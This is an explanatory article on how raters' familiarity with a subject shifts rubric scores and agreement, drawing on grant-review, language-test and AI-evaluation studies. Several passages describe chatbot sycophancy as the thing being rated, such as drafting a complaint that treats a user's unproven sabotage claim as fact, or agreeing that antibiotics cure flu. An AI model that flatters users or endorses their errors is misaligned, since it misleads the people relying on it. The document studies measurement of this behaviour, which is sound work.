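# How raters' familiarity with a subject changes scores and disagreement on a shared rubric

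## What a rubric score contains and what it means for a rater to be familiar with a subject

Rubric scoring is a way to judge work that has no answer key. A rater, who may be a person or a language model, reads each item and scores it on a shared rubric, which is a written list of criteria with a scale for each. Funding bodies use rubrics to compare grant applications, examiners use them to mark essays and clinical skills, and AI developers use them to judge what their models write. Raters rarely know the same amount about what they are scoring. Familiarity is what a rater knows, before scoring begins, about the subject, the item or the system that produced it. It can raise or lower that rater's scores, and it can reduce or increase disagreement between raters.

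Suppose four people score the same hundred chatbot replies for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The scale runs from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Asha and Ben have read research on sycophancy; Carla and Dan have not. One reply goes to a team lead who feels sure that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose, and who wants help with a complaint. The chatbot offers no opinion on the colleague's motives. It simply drafts the complaint as if the sabotage were a fact. Asha and Ben give the reply a 4, Carla and Dan a 2. (The raters are invented; the team lead comes from *FIGS* (2026), by Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, a set of test conversations for sycophancy.)

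The two-point gap has two plausible explanations. Asha and Ben's reading may have taught them to notice something the others missed, or it may have led them to see flattery where there is none.

### The parts of a score

It helps to write a score as a sum, with every part in points on the scale:

score = quality − difficulty − severity + reaction + chance

Quality is how much of the property the item really has, which here means how sycophantic the reply is. Difficulty is how hard it is to get a high score on a particular criterion. Severity is a rater's tendency to score lower than other people on the same items, and leniency is the opposite. Reaction is how a rater responds to a particular item, beyond their usual severity. Chance is everything else, such as a lapse of attention or a toss-up between 3 and 4.

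If the complaint draft has a true level of 3.5 and the criterion lowers scores by 0.3, Dan's 2 could come from a severity of 0.7, a reaction of −0.3 and a chance error of −0.2. Ben's 4 could come from the same true level, criterion effect and chance error, with a leniency of 0.4 and a reaction of +0.6 (he once worked for a boss like that). "Lenient" sounds wrong for Ben because a high score on a sycophancy scale is a harsh judgment of the chatbot. An analyst who wants "severe" to carry its everyday meaning has to flip the scale first.

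Rubric items can differ greatly in difficulty. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), 291 people recruited online rated chatbot conversations from 1 to 5 on a list of statements. The same people, reading the same conversations, gave an average of 3.80 to the statement that the chatbot was enthusiastic about the conversation and 2.74 to the statement that it showed excessive flattery.

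Differences in severity can be even larger, and they are easy to miss because a correlation measures whether two raters put essays in a similar order, not how high they mark. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve language models grade 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All twelve models' scores correlated about equally well with the human scores (.47 to .56), but the harshest and most generous models were 219 points apart on the same essays.

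Reaction and chance are harder to separate, because doing so requires repeated scores of one item by one rater. Such scores are easy to collect from language models. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, had each of four models rate every reply 100 times. People remember their earlier scores, so most exercises collect only one score per person per item. Statistical models of rating then estimate quality, difficulty and severity together, but leave reaction and chance combined in the remainder. One example is the Rasch model, which Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) apply to AI outputs in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*.

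Some rating habits can't be captured by a single offset per rater. Central tendency is the habit of scoring near the middle of the scale. If Dan is unsure what sycophancy looks like and gives nearly everything a 3, his average may look normal. A halo effect occurs when a rater's general impression affects scores on criteria that should be judged separately, as when Carla likes a reply's tone and also marks it up for factual accuracy.

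Eckes (2017) points out in *Rater effects* that raters construct a judgment from their professional experience, their expectations and their own understanding of what each point on the scale means. Familiarity with the subject can therefore change how severe Asha is, how she reacts to this reply, how much of the scale she uses and how much she has to guess, even though the reply itself stays the same.

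### Five kinds of familiarity

"Familiar with the subject" can mean at least five things, and they need not have the same effect.

Domain expertise comes from training or work in the field of the item being rated. For a chatbot reply, that field is the subject the user asked about. If a user insists that antibiotics cure flu and the chatbot agrees, a nurse sees that it gave in to an error, but a rater without medical knowledge may see a pleasant and helpful exchange.

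Asha and Ben have a different kind of familiarity, from reading about the phenomenon they are scoring. A person can know the sycophancy literature well and know nothing about antibiotics. What they have read also matters. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 dealt with chatbots openly agreeing with a user's factual error, while only one dealt with chatbots quietly lowering their standards or deferring to the user. If Asha's reading resembles that sample, it has prepared her well to score replies that openly agree with an error, but hardly at all to score the quieter forms of sycophancy.

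A rater may also know things about the item itself, such as who wrote it, what label it carries, or what score somebody expects it to get. OpenAI withdrew an update of its GPT-4o model in April 2025 after acknowledging that it was sycophantic. If Ben learns that a reply came from that version, he has reason to expect flattery before he reads it. The usual remedy is blinding, which means withholding such information. The two human annotators in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) saw the user's message, the reply and the rubric, but not the name of the model.

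Blinding is less effective at removing the effects of a rater's familiarity with the system. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day may recognise its phrasing even with the name removed, and may be so used to its warmth that they no longer notice it.

Practice with rating is separate from all of these. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish contrast large testing companies, where many raters make a career of scoring, with firms that supply ratings to AI developers and hire subject experts for temporary projects. Some research has found few large rater effects in the testing companies' pools. A cardiologist on a two-week contract may know far more about the content than a career rater but have no settled idea of what separates a 3 from a 4.

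People who have one of these kinds of knowledge tend to have the others. Asha and Ben probably use chatbots more than Carla and Dan do, and they may guess which model wrote what. Comparing the two pairs alone therefore can't show that the reading caused the gap.

### Three effects on the scores

Familiarity can shift the average score, change how much raters differ, or change discrimination, which is how well the scores separate items that have the property being rated from items that don't. The invented scores below show each effect separately. Carla and Dan rate one reply that flatters the user and one honest reply, before and after reading about the subject.

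| | Flattering reply (Carla, Dan) | Honest reply (Carla, Dan) | Overall average | Gap between raters | Gap between replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 4, 3 | 3, 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Average shifts | 5, 4 | 4, 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Spread widens | 5, 2 | 4, 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Discrimination improves | 5, 4 | 2, 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The flattering reply gets the same scores, 5 and 4, after a shift alone as after a gain in discrimination, so the honest reply's scores are needed to tell which occurred.

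Research on misinformation has had this problem. Bad News is a browser game that teaches players six techniques for spreading false stories, and early studies found that players afterwards rated fake headlines as less reliable. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, describe a re-analysis of the earlier data that also included the ratings of true headlines. In all but two cases, players had become more suspicious of news in general and no better at telling true from false. In one experiment with 198 people, players' general suspicion rose by 0.47 standard deviations, while their ability to tell true from false rose by 0.09, too little to distinguish from zero. Seabrooke and colleagues then ran their own study with 150 Indian participants and found no change in either measure. However, in the experiments reported in *Feedback exercises boost discernment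 of misinformation*, players who also did exercises with feedback got better at telling real news from fake, mainly because they became more accurate about the real news.

Domain knowledge can also help people tell items apart. In *Prevalence of neuromyths among psychology students*, psychology students and trainee teachers judged statements about the brain, some true and some popular myths. The two groups accepted nearly the same number of true statements (12.1 and 12.3 on average), but the psychology students accepted fewer myths (6.7 against 8.5). If familiarity had the same effect on Asha and Ben, they would score the flattering replies about as high as Carla and Dan do, and the honest ones lower.

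Sometimes it is unclear from a published average whether raters shifted their scores or discriminated more sharply between items. Ye and colleagues asked 106 researchers on sycophancy and related topics to rate 24 descriptions of chatbot behaviour on a seven-point scale from highly non-sycophantic to highly sycophantic. Researchers who work on the psychological and social side of AI gave higher ratings than the others in all four groups of behaviours, by 0.27 to 0.37 points. Ye and colleagues interpret this shift as a broader idea of what counts as sycophancy. However, they had first reversed the scores of nine items that describe the opposite of sycophancy, such as correcting the user's errors. A higher reversed score means that the researcher rated the behaviour as less sycophantic, so some of the apparent shift may be sharper discrimination. The comparison is also exploratory, and nearly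 half of the respondents belonged to more than one research area.

### When a higher score is truer and when it is a bias

In the team lead example, suppose the hundred replies include a second answer to the same message. The chatbot acknowledges how frustrating the missed deadline must be and adds that a missed deadline does not prove intent. Asha and Ben again give a 4, and Carla and Dan again give a 2.

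Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a rule that separates the two replies. A reply is sycophantic only if the user has signalled a belief, preference or self-image, the reply moves towards that signal, and that move makes it less truthful or less careful with evidence. The complaint draft meets all three conditions, so the 4 is the better score, though an unprepared reader could overlook the sycophancy because the draft never openly agrees with the user. The sympathetic reply acknowledges a feeling but doesn't compromise on the facts, so by the same rule a 4 is a mistake.

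Asha and Ben could have picked up the mistake from ELEPHANT, an earlier benchmark. Pulipaka and colleagues object that ELEPHANT counts acknowledging feelings towards its sycophancy score, so warranted warmth can register as a fault. A rater used to that approach may apply it to a rubric that doesn't include it.

Carla and Dan are not a neutral baseline either, because warmth may sway them. In two samples from Rehani and colleagues, readers also found the chatbots they considered more sycophantic to be more empathetic (correlations of .32 and .24). Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* that users tend to prefer sycophantic chatbots and do not always notice the sycophancy.

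The same team ran an experiment that comes close to giving Carla a short briefing. They had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot they had instructed to take the user's side. Some participants saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and they rated it as slightly less objective than the others did (by 0.11 standard deviations). Given the chatbot's instructions, the lower rating was also more accurate. But every participant talked to that same chatbot, so the experiment can't rule out that the banner would have lowered an honest chatbot's rating just as much.

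An agreement coefficient summarises how far raters agree, usually with 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for what chance would produce. Asha and Ben could have a high coefficient and both be wrong, because two people who learned what sycophancy is from the same papers will tend to make the same mistakes. Eckes warns that strong consensus can go together with low accuracy, and NCIEA's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020) likewise says of school tests that agreement statistics cannot establish the amount or type of inaccuracy.

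Consistency within one school establishes little about what a score measures, and research on sycophancy provides a good example. SycEval, a benchmark that checks whether a model abandons its answer when the user objects, ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model tested, while ELEPHANT, which looks at validation and tone in personal advice, ranks it as the least. Ye and colleagues attribute the reversal to the two benchmarks measuring different behaviours under the same name.

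Experts also don't agree with one another closely enough to give Asha and Ben much authority. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, the average rating across all 106 researchers had a reliability of .960, where 1 would mean that ratings differ only because the behaviours differ. A single researcher's ratings had a reliability of .184. The standard formula for averaging raters predicts about .31 for the average of two researchers.

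Items with a known answer can show whether familiarity makes raters more discerning or only more suspicious. Rehani and colleagues used conversations with chatbots that earlier researchers had instructed either to flatter and agree or to challenge the user. Members of the public gave the flatterers an average of 4.09 and the challengers 2.70, so people need no special reading to spot sycophancy that blatant. If Asha and Ben gave the flatterers 4.6 and the challengers 2.2, their reading would have made them better at telling the two apart. Scores of 4.6 and 3.2, both higher than the public's, would mean that they had only become more suspicious. The complaint draft is a harder case, because its correct score can't be known until the rubric specifies whether going along with a premise counts as sycophancy.

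## How knowledge of the field changes the scores people give to other people's work

Funding bodies usually send a research proposal to people who work on the same topic. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) instead assigned reviewers at random in a real grant competition at an American medical school. This let them compare the scores that the same proposal received from reviewers who knew its subject well and from reviewers who didn't.

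The competition received 150 short proposals, about six pages on average, for research on diseases of the hormone system. The team recruited 142 researchers from the host university to score them. Roughly a third had published on these diseases, another third had only written papers with someone who had, and the rest had no link to the field. Each evaluator scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 on their likely impact on patients, care or research, which produced 2,130 evaluations. The evaluators didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

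A librarian tagged each proposal with terms from the index that the US National Library of Medicine uses for journal articles. To measure how close a proposal was to an evaluator's own work, the team compared the proposal's terms with those attached to the evaluator's papers. They then ranked all the pairs of proposals and evaluators from closest to most distant.

Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals that were closer to their own work. The expected score was 1.1 points higher for the most distant pairs of evaluator and proposal than for the closest. That estimate partly compares different evaluators, some of whom may be harsher than others. When the team compared each evaluator's scores only with that evaluator's other scores, the difference was 0.86 points, with a standard error of 0.33. This comparison removes the effects of the proposal's quality and the evaluator's severity, so the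 remaining difference depends on how well the evaluator knows the subject.

If an organiser pairs a specialist at the 10th percentile of distance with a colleague at the 90th, the estimate implies that the specialist will score about 0.7 points lower, even if the two are equally severe overall. This is directional disagreement, in which one rater scores consistently higher than the other, and it doesn't shrink as the two score more proposals.

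The team also found that evaluators who had never published on hormone diseases gave scores 0.37 points higher on average than those who had. Evaluators received proposals at random, but their research backgrounds were not randomly assigned, so the two groups may differ in other ways too. The comparison within each evaluator is therefore stronger evidence.

### Three explanations for the specialists' lower scores

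Boudreau and colleagues consider three reasons why distance might affect a score.

| Explanation | Scores from closer evaluators | What else to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy signals | About the same on average, or higher | More scattered scores from distant evaluators |
| Private interest | Higher, to promote their field, or lower, to hold back rivals | A strong reaction to the very closest work, and large differences between evaluators |
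| Limited attention | Lower, if flaws are harder to see than merits | A gradual change with distance, similar for most evaluators |

If evaluators receive noisy signals of a proposal's quality, those who know less about its subject have to guess more. Their scores scatter more widely around the proposal's true quality but aren't too high or too low on average. Evaluators who also mark down whatever they are unsure about would give lower scores to proposals far from their own field.

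The limited-attention explanation, which the team calls bounded rationality, is that nobody takes in everything in a proposal, and what people notice depends on what they know. Suppose a proposal involves measuring a hormone in the blood of mice. A heart specialist and a hormone specialist can both see why the disease matters, but only the hormone specialist knows that the planned test can't detect the hormone at the levels found in mice. If merits are generally easier to see than flaws, most of the extra things a specialist notices will be flaws.

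The results fit limited attention best. Noisy signals can't explain why distant evaluators gave higher scores, and distant evaluators' scores were no more scattered than those of close evaluators. Private interest is harder to rule out, because evaluators who wanted to hold back rivals would also give close proposals lower scores. The team argues that this motive would lower scores especially sharply for the closest work, or affect some evaluators much more than others. Instead, scores rose steadily with distance. If individual reactions follow a bell curve, as the team's model assumes, its estimates imply that about 99 in 100 evaluators gave higher scores to more distant proposals.

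The team also found no sign that the effect of distance depended on an evaluator's seniority or gender. These checks are weak because they used only 689 of the pairs. The estimate is compatible with an effect anywhere from 1.9 points smaller to 1.0 points larger for senior evaluators than for junior ones. Nobody recorded which flaws each evaluator noticed, so the evidence for limited attention comes mainly from ruling out other explanations.

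A trial at three medical journals gives the explanation some independent support. Rethlefsen and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 400 review articles to ordinary peer review, either alone or with an added invitation to a librarian who specialises in literature searches. Editors were 13.8 percentage points more likely to reject articles in the librarian group at the first decision after review. The trial found no measurable improvement in the articles' reporting, but Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, a review of 52 randomised experiments, considers the rejections the more important result. More rejections would be expected if specialists notice flaws that others miss. However, the librarian group usually had an extra reviewer, and any extra reviewer may find something to criticise.

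A high score on a sycophancy scale is a criticism, so the limited-attention explanation predicts that whenever Asha and Ben's reading helps them spot flattery, they will give higher scores than Carla and Dan.

### Whether the specialists' ranking is better

Sending every proposal to its closest specialist could lower scores without changing which proposals win. Boudreau and colleagues simulated that policy by ranking the 150 proposals by the score from each one's closest evaluator, then comparing this with the ranking by the average score from all its evaluators, about 14 per proposal. Proposals moved an average of 31.8 places. Two unrelated orderings of 150 items would differ by an average of about 50 places, so the specialists and the wider group agreed only loosely.

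Some of that movement must be noise, since one person's score is less stable than the average of 14. Boudreau and colleagues adjusted the specialists' scores for each person's general severity and for the remaining differences in distance. If noise caused the disagreement, removing some of it should have brought the two rankings closer together, but among the better proposals the adjustment moved them further apart. They conclude that specialists notice subtle differences between good proposals that a wider group misses, and that the specialists' ranking is more meaningful.

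This evidence is only suggestive. The simulation does not include project outcomes, so it can show that specialists differ systematically from the wider group but not that they are right. A prejudice common among specialists could produce the same pattern.

Knowing a field well may not help evaluators much in judging an idea that is new to everyone. The team measured novelty by counting the pairs of index terms in a proposal that had never appeared together in a published article. Evaluators gave lower scores to the most novel fifth of proposals, and the team found no sign that closeness to the subject changed this. This result is correlational, unlike the result on distance. The most novel proposals may have been worse, although the link remained when the team adjusted for the applicant's publication record, the topic and the proposal's format.

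### Reviewers who favour their own area

Danielle Li studied grant committees at the US National Institutes of Health in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017) and found that reviewers' familiarity with an applicant's area helped the applicant. Reviewers were better informed about projects in their own area, but also biased towards them.

Li had to separate two effects that can both make a committee more likely to fund a good application. Suppose a committee funds 10% of weak applications and 30% of strong ones when no reviewer knows the applicant's work. If it funds 15% and 35% when a reviewer does know the work, the applicants have gained the same advantage regardless of quality, which Li counts as bias. If it funds 5% and 40%, the reviewer has helped the committee tell weak from strong, which she counts as information. (The percentages are invented.)

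In her statistical model, the two effects have separate terms. Leaving out the adjustments for how competitive funding was and for the applicant's background, it is:

chance of funding = a + b × quality + c × closeness + d × quality × closeness

The coefficient c measures bias, because it changes the chance of funding by the same amount at every level of quality, while d measures information, because it makes the decision depend more on quality when a reviewer is close to the applicant's work.

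The model requires a measure of quality for rejected applications as well as funded ones. In an earlier draft of the study, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), Li explains how she measured this for 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005. Applicants for these large grants often describe research they have nearly finished, and they tend to publish it whether or not they get the money. Li looked for papers on each application's topic that the applicant published within a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have paid for the work, and counted how often other scientists later cited them.

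Li treated a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get cited more, so simply comparing applicants who were close to reviewers with those who weren't would mix closeness with quality. Li instead compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same total number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent committee members. Permanent members serve four-year terms and have more influence than temporary ones, though their scientific qualifications are similar. As a check on this comparison, the online appendix to *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* shows that applicants cited by two reviewers were of statistically similar quality whether those reviewers were permanent, temporary or one of each.

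According to the draft, each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as a quarter of a standard deviation improvement in quality. The link between quality and the committee's verdict was also more than 50% stronger for applicants close to at least one permanent member. In the published article, Li concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) estimates that excluding closely linked reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by about 3%.

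The study is observational, and its conclusion about bias depends on citations being a fair measure of quality. If well-known scientists are cited more simply because they are well known, some favouritism towards them will look deserved. Li acknowledges that this would make her underestimate the bias.

### Why familiarity helps some applicants and hurts others

NIH reviewers knew whose application they were reading and discussed it in committee, where they could influence one another, whereas Boudreau and colleagues' evaluators worked alone and saw no names. The studies also measured closeness differently. Sharing index terms with a proposal indicates knowledge of its subject, but a reviewer may cite an applicant partly out of respect or because of a professional connection.

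Knowing applicants' names doesn't seem to explain the different results on its own. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016) analysed 1,450 reviews of 725 biomedical applications in which reviewers could identify the applicants. Two reviewers scored each application without discussing it and rated their own expertise on its subject. Those who claimed more expertise tended to give harsher scores, as in the blinded experiment. The seniority of the reviewer and the applicant could alter this relationship, which the team takes as a hint that professional networks had some influence.

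This is a correlation within a narrow range of self-rated knowledge, because the organisers picked reviewers for their expertise and 90% rated themselves in the top two bands of the scale. But a habit of choosing low numbers can't explain it. The best rating on both scales was 1, so a reviewer with that habit would have looked both more expert and more generous.

Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024), in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, found that specialists were more generous even before any committee discussion, so discussion may not explain Li's result any more than names do. They studied 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder. They used a language model to compare the text of each proposal with the titles and abstracts of the reviewer's publications, and counted the reviewer as an expert in the closest quarter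 of pairs. With scores sorted into fifths and 1 as the best, experts averaged 2.85 and other reviewers 3.01.

| Study | How it measured closeness | Applicant's name | Reviewer's role | Closer reviewers were | Random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boudreau and colleagues | Overlap in index terms | Hidden | Recruited for one competition | Harsher | Yes |
| Li | Reviewer had cited the applicant | Visible | Sat on a committee | More favourable | No |
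| Gallo and colleagues | Reviewer's own rating | Visible | Usually recruited for one application | Harsher | No |
| Franzoni and colleagues | Similarity of texts | Visible | Sat on a committee | Slightly more generous | No |

The reviewer's role fits the pattern better than the applicant's name does. Reviewers closer to the subject were more favourable in the two studies of standing committees, whose members may want more of the money to go to their own field. They were harsher when an organiser had recruited them for a single competition or application. This is only a conjecture, because the four studies differ in many other ways. If it is right, people hired to score essays or chatbot replies should score more like the harsher specialists, since they usually have no field to promote.

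### Whether specialists predict results better

Unlike Boudreau and colleagues, Franzoni and colleagues could also check what happened to the projects. They followed the funded ones for at least five years and counted publications, citations and public attention. Projects that an expert scored one fifth worse produced 20% fewer publications and 63% fewer citations. Scores from the other reviewers didn't predict any of the outcomes.

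Experts still made large mistakes, mainly when they were enthusiastic about a project. To measure error, the team sorted projects into fifths, once by a reviewer's score and once by their later results, and compared the two. Experts were more accurate than other reviewers when they gave low scores, but less accurate when they gave the best score. They may overrate the importance of their own field, favor proposals that confirm what they expect, or deliberately promote weaker projects. It's impossible to tell from the data which of these reasons apply.

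A funder that followed this evidence would trust a specialist's rejection more than a specialist's praise, and wouldn't expect adding specialists to the panel to correct the overrating. Averaging cancels errors when some scores are too high and others are too low, but if specialists overrate the same kinds of project, their average will also be too high.

The evidence has two important weaknesses. Programme officers chose the reviewers, so specialists may have received proposals whose results were easier to predict. Franzoni and colleagues compare each reviewer with their own record, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. They also have results only for funded projects, and those funded despite a low score are probably unusual. Their statistical correction for this assumes that a reviewer's workload affects which proposals get funded but is unrelated to the proposals' quality.

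A randomised trial could remove the first weakness. *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance* (Franzoni, 2025) registers one that randomly assigns each reviewer to a proposal close to their work or to one further away. Reviewers then predict the project's results, and the trial compares their predictions with the actual results. *Causal impact of content expertise on predictions of biomedical research outcomes* (Franzoni and Stanaj, 2026) gives mid-March 2026 as the trial's expected end date.

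Eminence is a poor substitute for knowing the subject, at least when judging proposals. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had somewhat more influence on the Novo Nordisk Foundation's decisions, but their scores predicted results no better than other reviewers' scores did. Eminence may matter more when judging a person's whole career. *Top Researchers on Scientific Committees* (Makany and Zinovyeva, 2026) studied Italy's system for qualifying academics, which assigned evaluators at random, and found that committees with better-published members chose candidates who went on to have more successful careers and more citations. This result is about eminence rather than familiarity, because someone who has published widely isn't necessarily a specialist in a candidate's topic.

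### Whether specialists agree with one another

In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, reviewers whom a funder had chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members did.

One possible reason specialists disagree more is that they know different things. A statistician and a surgeon reviewing the same proposed clinical trial may each find a serious flaw that the other misses. But funders also chose which applications went to specialists, and those may have been the hardest to judge. In the randomised experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, closeness to the subject made no detectable difference to how much scores varied.

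In Norway, Hesselberg and colleagues measured how far each score was from the average for the same application, then looked at what accounted for the differences. Stable tendencies of individual reviewers accounted for 3.1% of the variation and the application for 24.1%, while over half remained unexplained. Replacing a few reviewers who often disagreed with the others would therefore not have made much difference. These figures measure the size of the disagreements but not their direction, so specialists could still have scored slightly but consistently higher or lower than others.

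### Familiar accents in language tests

In a speaking test, familiarity with the test-taker's first language can make their speech easier to understand. When a Spanish speaker mispronounces an English word, an examiner who has studied Spanish may recognise it even if another examiner does not.

Winke, Gass and Myford (2013), in *Raters' L2 background as a potential source of bias in rating oral performance*, had 107 raters score 432 speech samples from the TOEFL, a test of English. The speakers' first languages were Spanish, Chinese and Korean. Raters who had studied Spanish were more lenient towards Spanish speakers, and those who had studied Chinese were more lenient towards Chinese speakers. The pattern was not statistically significant for Korean. The analysis adjusted for each rater's overall severity, so the results can't be explained by students of Spanish, for example, being lenient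 towards everyone. But the raters had chosen which language to study, and someone who likes Spanish speakers could be more likely both to learn Spanish and to give its speakers higher scores.

Exposure to an accent at work seems to have a similar effect. Carey, Mannell and Dunn (2011), in *Does a rater's familiarity with a candidate's pronunciation affect the rating...?*, collected pronunciation scores from 99 examiners for IELTS, another English test, at centres in five places, including India and Korea. Examiners tended to give higher scores when they were familiar with the candidate's accent. This finding is also correlational. Examiners in India hear more Indian accents than examiners in New Zealand do, but their marking habits may also differ.

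These results are consistent with limited attention if familiarity helps the rater notice merits instead of flaws. Knowing Spanish, for example, helps a rater make out words spoken in a Spanish accent, whereas a hormone specialist is better able to find problems in a proposal. Someone planning a rating exercise can ask in advance whether raters unfamiliar with the subject are more likely to miss merits or flaws.

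Whether the more lenient score is more accurate depends on what the rubric is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure how much English a candidate knows, the rater who understands more of the speech has better evidence. If it is meant to measure how easily an ordinary listener would understand the candidate, that rater is a poor stand-in for the listener, and the extra leniency is an error.

### Practice at rating

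Hesselberg and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewers who rated many grant applications were stricter and more reliable than those who rated few. They also cite a study by Seeber and colleagues of more than 50,000 applications for European Union funding, in which reviewers with experience of earlier rounds of the same scheme disagreed less.

Practised raters may therefore be stricter, as specialists are, but agree with each other more than specialists do, perhaps because they have a settled idea of what each score means. These findings are correlational, and selection may explain part of them. If a funder invites back its most consistent reviewers, its experienced reviewers will agree well even if they learned nothing from practice.

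Years of experience are also hard to measure from funders' records. Hesselberg and colleagues had no record of reviewing done before their data began, so they used the share of young reviewers on an application to stand in for inexperience. The reviewers' age mix had little influence on disagreement. But a 60-year-old professor may be reviewing for the first time, while a younger colleague may have already scored a hundred applications. Recording how many items each rater has scored, and on which rubric, would help organisers find out whether practice matters in their own exercise.

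## Experts and non-experts as graders of AI outputs

Evidence from grant review suggests that experts hired to grade AI outputs will be harsher than non-experts. Experts are mostly harsher when grading supportive conversations, but they also differ from one another, sometimes by more than a point on a five-point scale.

### Empathy and emotional support

In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) compared three experts with crowdworkers, people paid online for small tasks. Both groups rated 200 text conversations in which one party describes a personal problem and the other tries to help, using 21 questions from four rubrics with scales of three, five or seven points. People wrote all the supportive messages, so the gap between the groups' ratings might be different for a chatbot's messages.

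Crowdworkers gave higher average scores than experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Three of the 21 ask about faults, such as dismissing the other person's emotions, so a higher score on those is a criticism. The crowdworkers were therefore more generous on at least 15 questions.

In one conversation, the supporter replied that "we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats one person's trouble as something that happens to everyone. One of four crowdworkers agreed, while the others thought it validated the person's emotions, encouraged them to say more or showed understanding. In 48% of the conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding. No two experts ever disagreed in that way.

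Kumar and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers gave credit for good intentions while experts judged the wording. The crowdworkers may also have put in less effort. Lack of training doesn't seem to fully explain the difference, because the crowdworkers for one of the rubrics had an hour of training and still had lower reliability than the experts.

For one rubric, however, the people who had asked for support also rated how the replies made them feel, and on six of the nine questions their ratings were closer to the crowdworkers' than to the experts'. The median weighted kappa, an agreement coefficient that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.33 with the crowdworkers and 0.11 with the experts. Kumar and colleagues caution that support-seekers and crowdworkers may both have been polite, which would make their scores similar. But if a score is meant to record whether someone felt understood,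 it is hard to justify preferring an expert's rating to that person's own.

A chatbot that comforts someone can also agree with a doubtful account of who is to blame. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) call this endorsement and distinguish it from soothing and from reframing, which offers the person another way to see the situation. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 answer Reddit posts, then recruited two raters from a university counselling programme and 94 members of the American public. For each reply, raters marked nine behaviours as present or absent and scored those present from 1 to 4. Both trained raters graded the same 60 replies, and about three lay people graded each reply.

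A majority of the lay raters spotted 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that the trained raters agreed on, or 60%, though with so few instances the true rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%. Where both trained raters saw no endorsement, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time. For soothing, the lay majority found 86% of the instances, but also saw it in 41% of the cases where both trained raters had marked it absent. Lay raters thus credited the chatbot with more soothing than the trained raters did and noticed less of its endorsement, and both differences make it look better.

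The reply that drafts the team lead's complaint as if the sabotage were a fact is a clear case of endorsement, so Carla and Dan's low score is about what one would expect from people without training. Asha and Ben's identical 4s are more surprising, because the trained raters in the study agreed well about soothing (weighted kappa 0.80) but much less about endorsement (0.40, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.64). The lay raters' average agreed with the trained raters' average about as well (0.41). Averaging raises the lay figure by removing some noise, but two people who agree this loosely are a weak standard for judging anyone else. The lay raters also used an adapted version of the rubric, so its wording may explain part of the gap.

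Chi and colleagues also had the model answer each post as a close friend and as a therapist. The friend's replies endorsed more and reframed less, but lay raters found the two about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4). They interpret this as a blind spot in helpfulness ratings. That may be right, but the replies differed in endorsement by only about 0.3 standard deviations, and a reader could notice that a reply takes the user's side and still find it helpful.

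### Summaries and translations

Lay and expert scores were almost unrelated for news summaries, though they were at least loosely related for supportive messages. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) analysed the ratings in SummEval, a 2021 collection of 1,600 summaries that 16 systems wrote of 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers scored each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The correlation between the two panels' average scores ranged from 0.01 to 0.07.

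Each crowdworker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so they weren't answering at random. But their scores depended on which article was summarized, not on which system wrote the summary. The system accounted for about 1% of the variation in the crowd's scores, no more than chance would produce, compared with 18% to 34% in the experts' scores. A developer couldn't have used the crowd's scores to find out which system writes the best summaries, despite the agreement among crowdworkers.

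Expertise may not explain why the experts' and crowdworkers' scores differed. The experts rated in two rounds and could see one another's scores in the second, while the crowdworkers rated once and alone. SummEval reports an agreement coefficient of 0.41 for the experts in the first round and 0.71 in the second. The crowdworkers' coefficient was 0.49, so the experts agreed slightly less than the crowdworkers until they saw one another's scores. Narayanan concludes that the panels aren't interchangeable, but does not conclude that the crowdworkers were less skilled. The correlations also can't show which panel was harsher.

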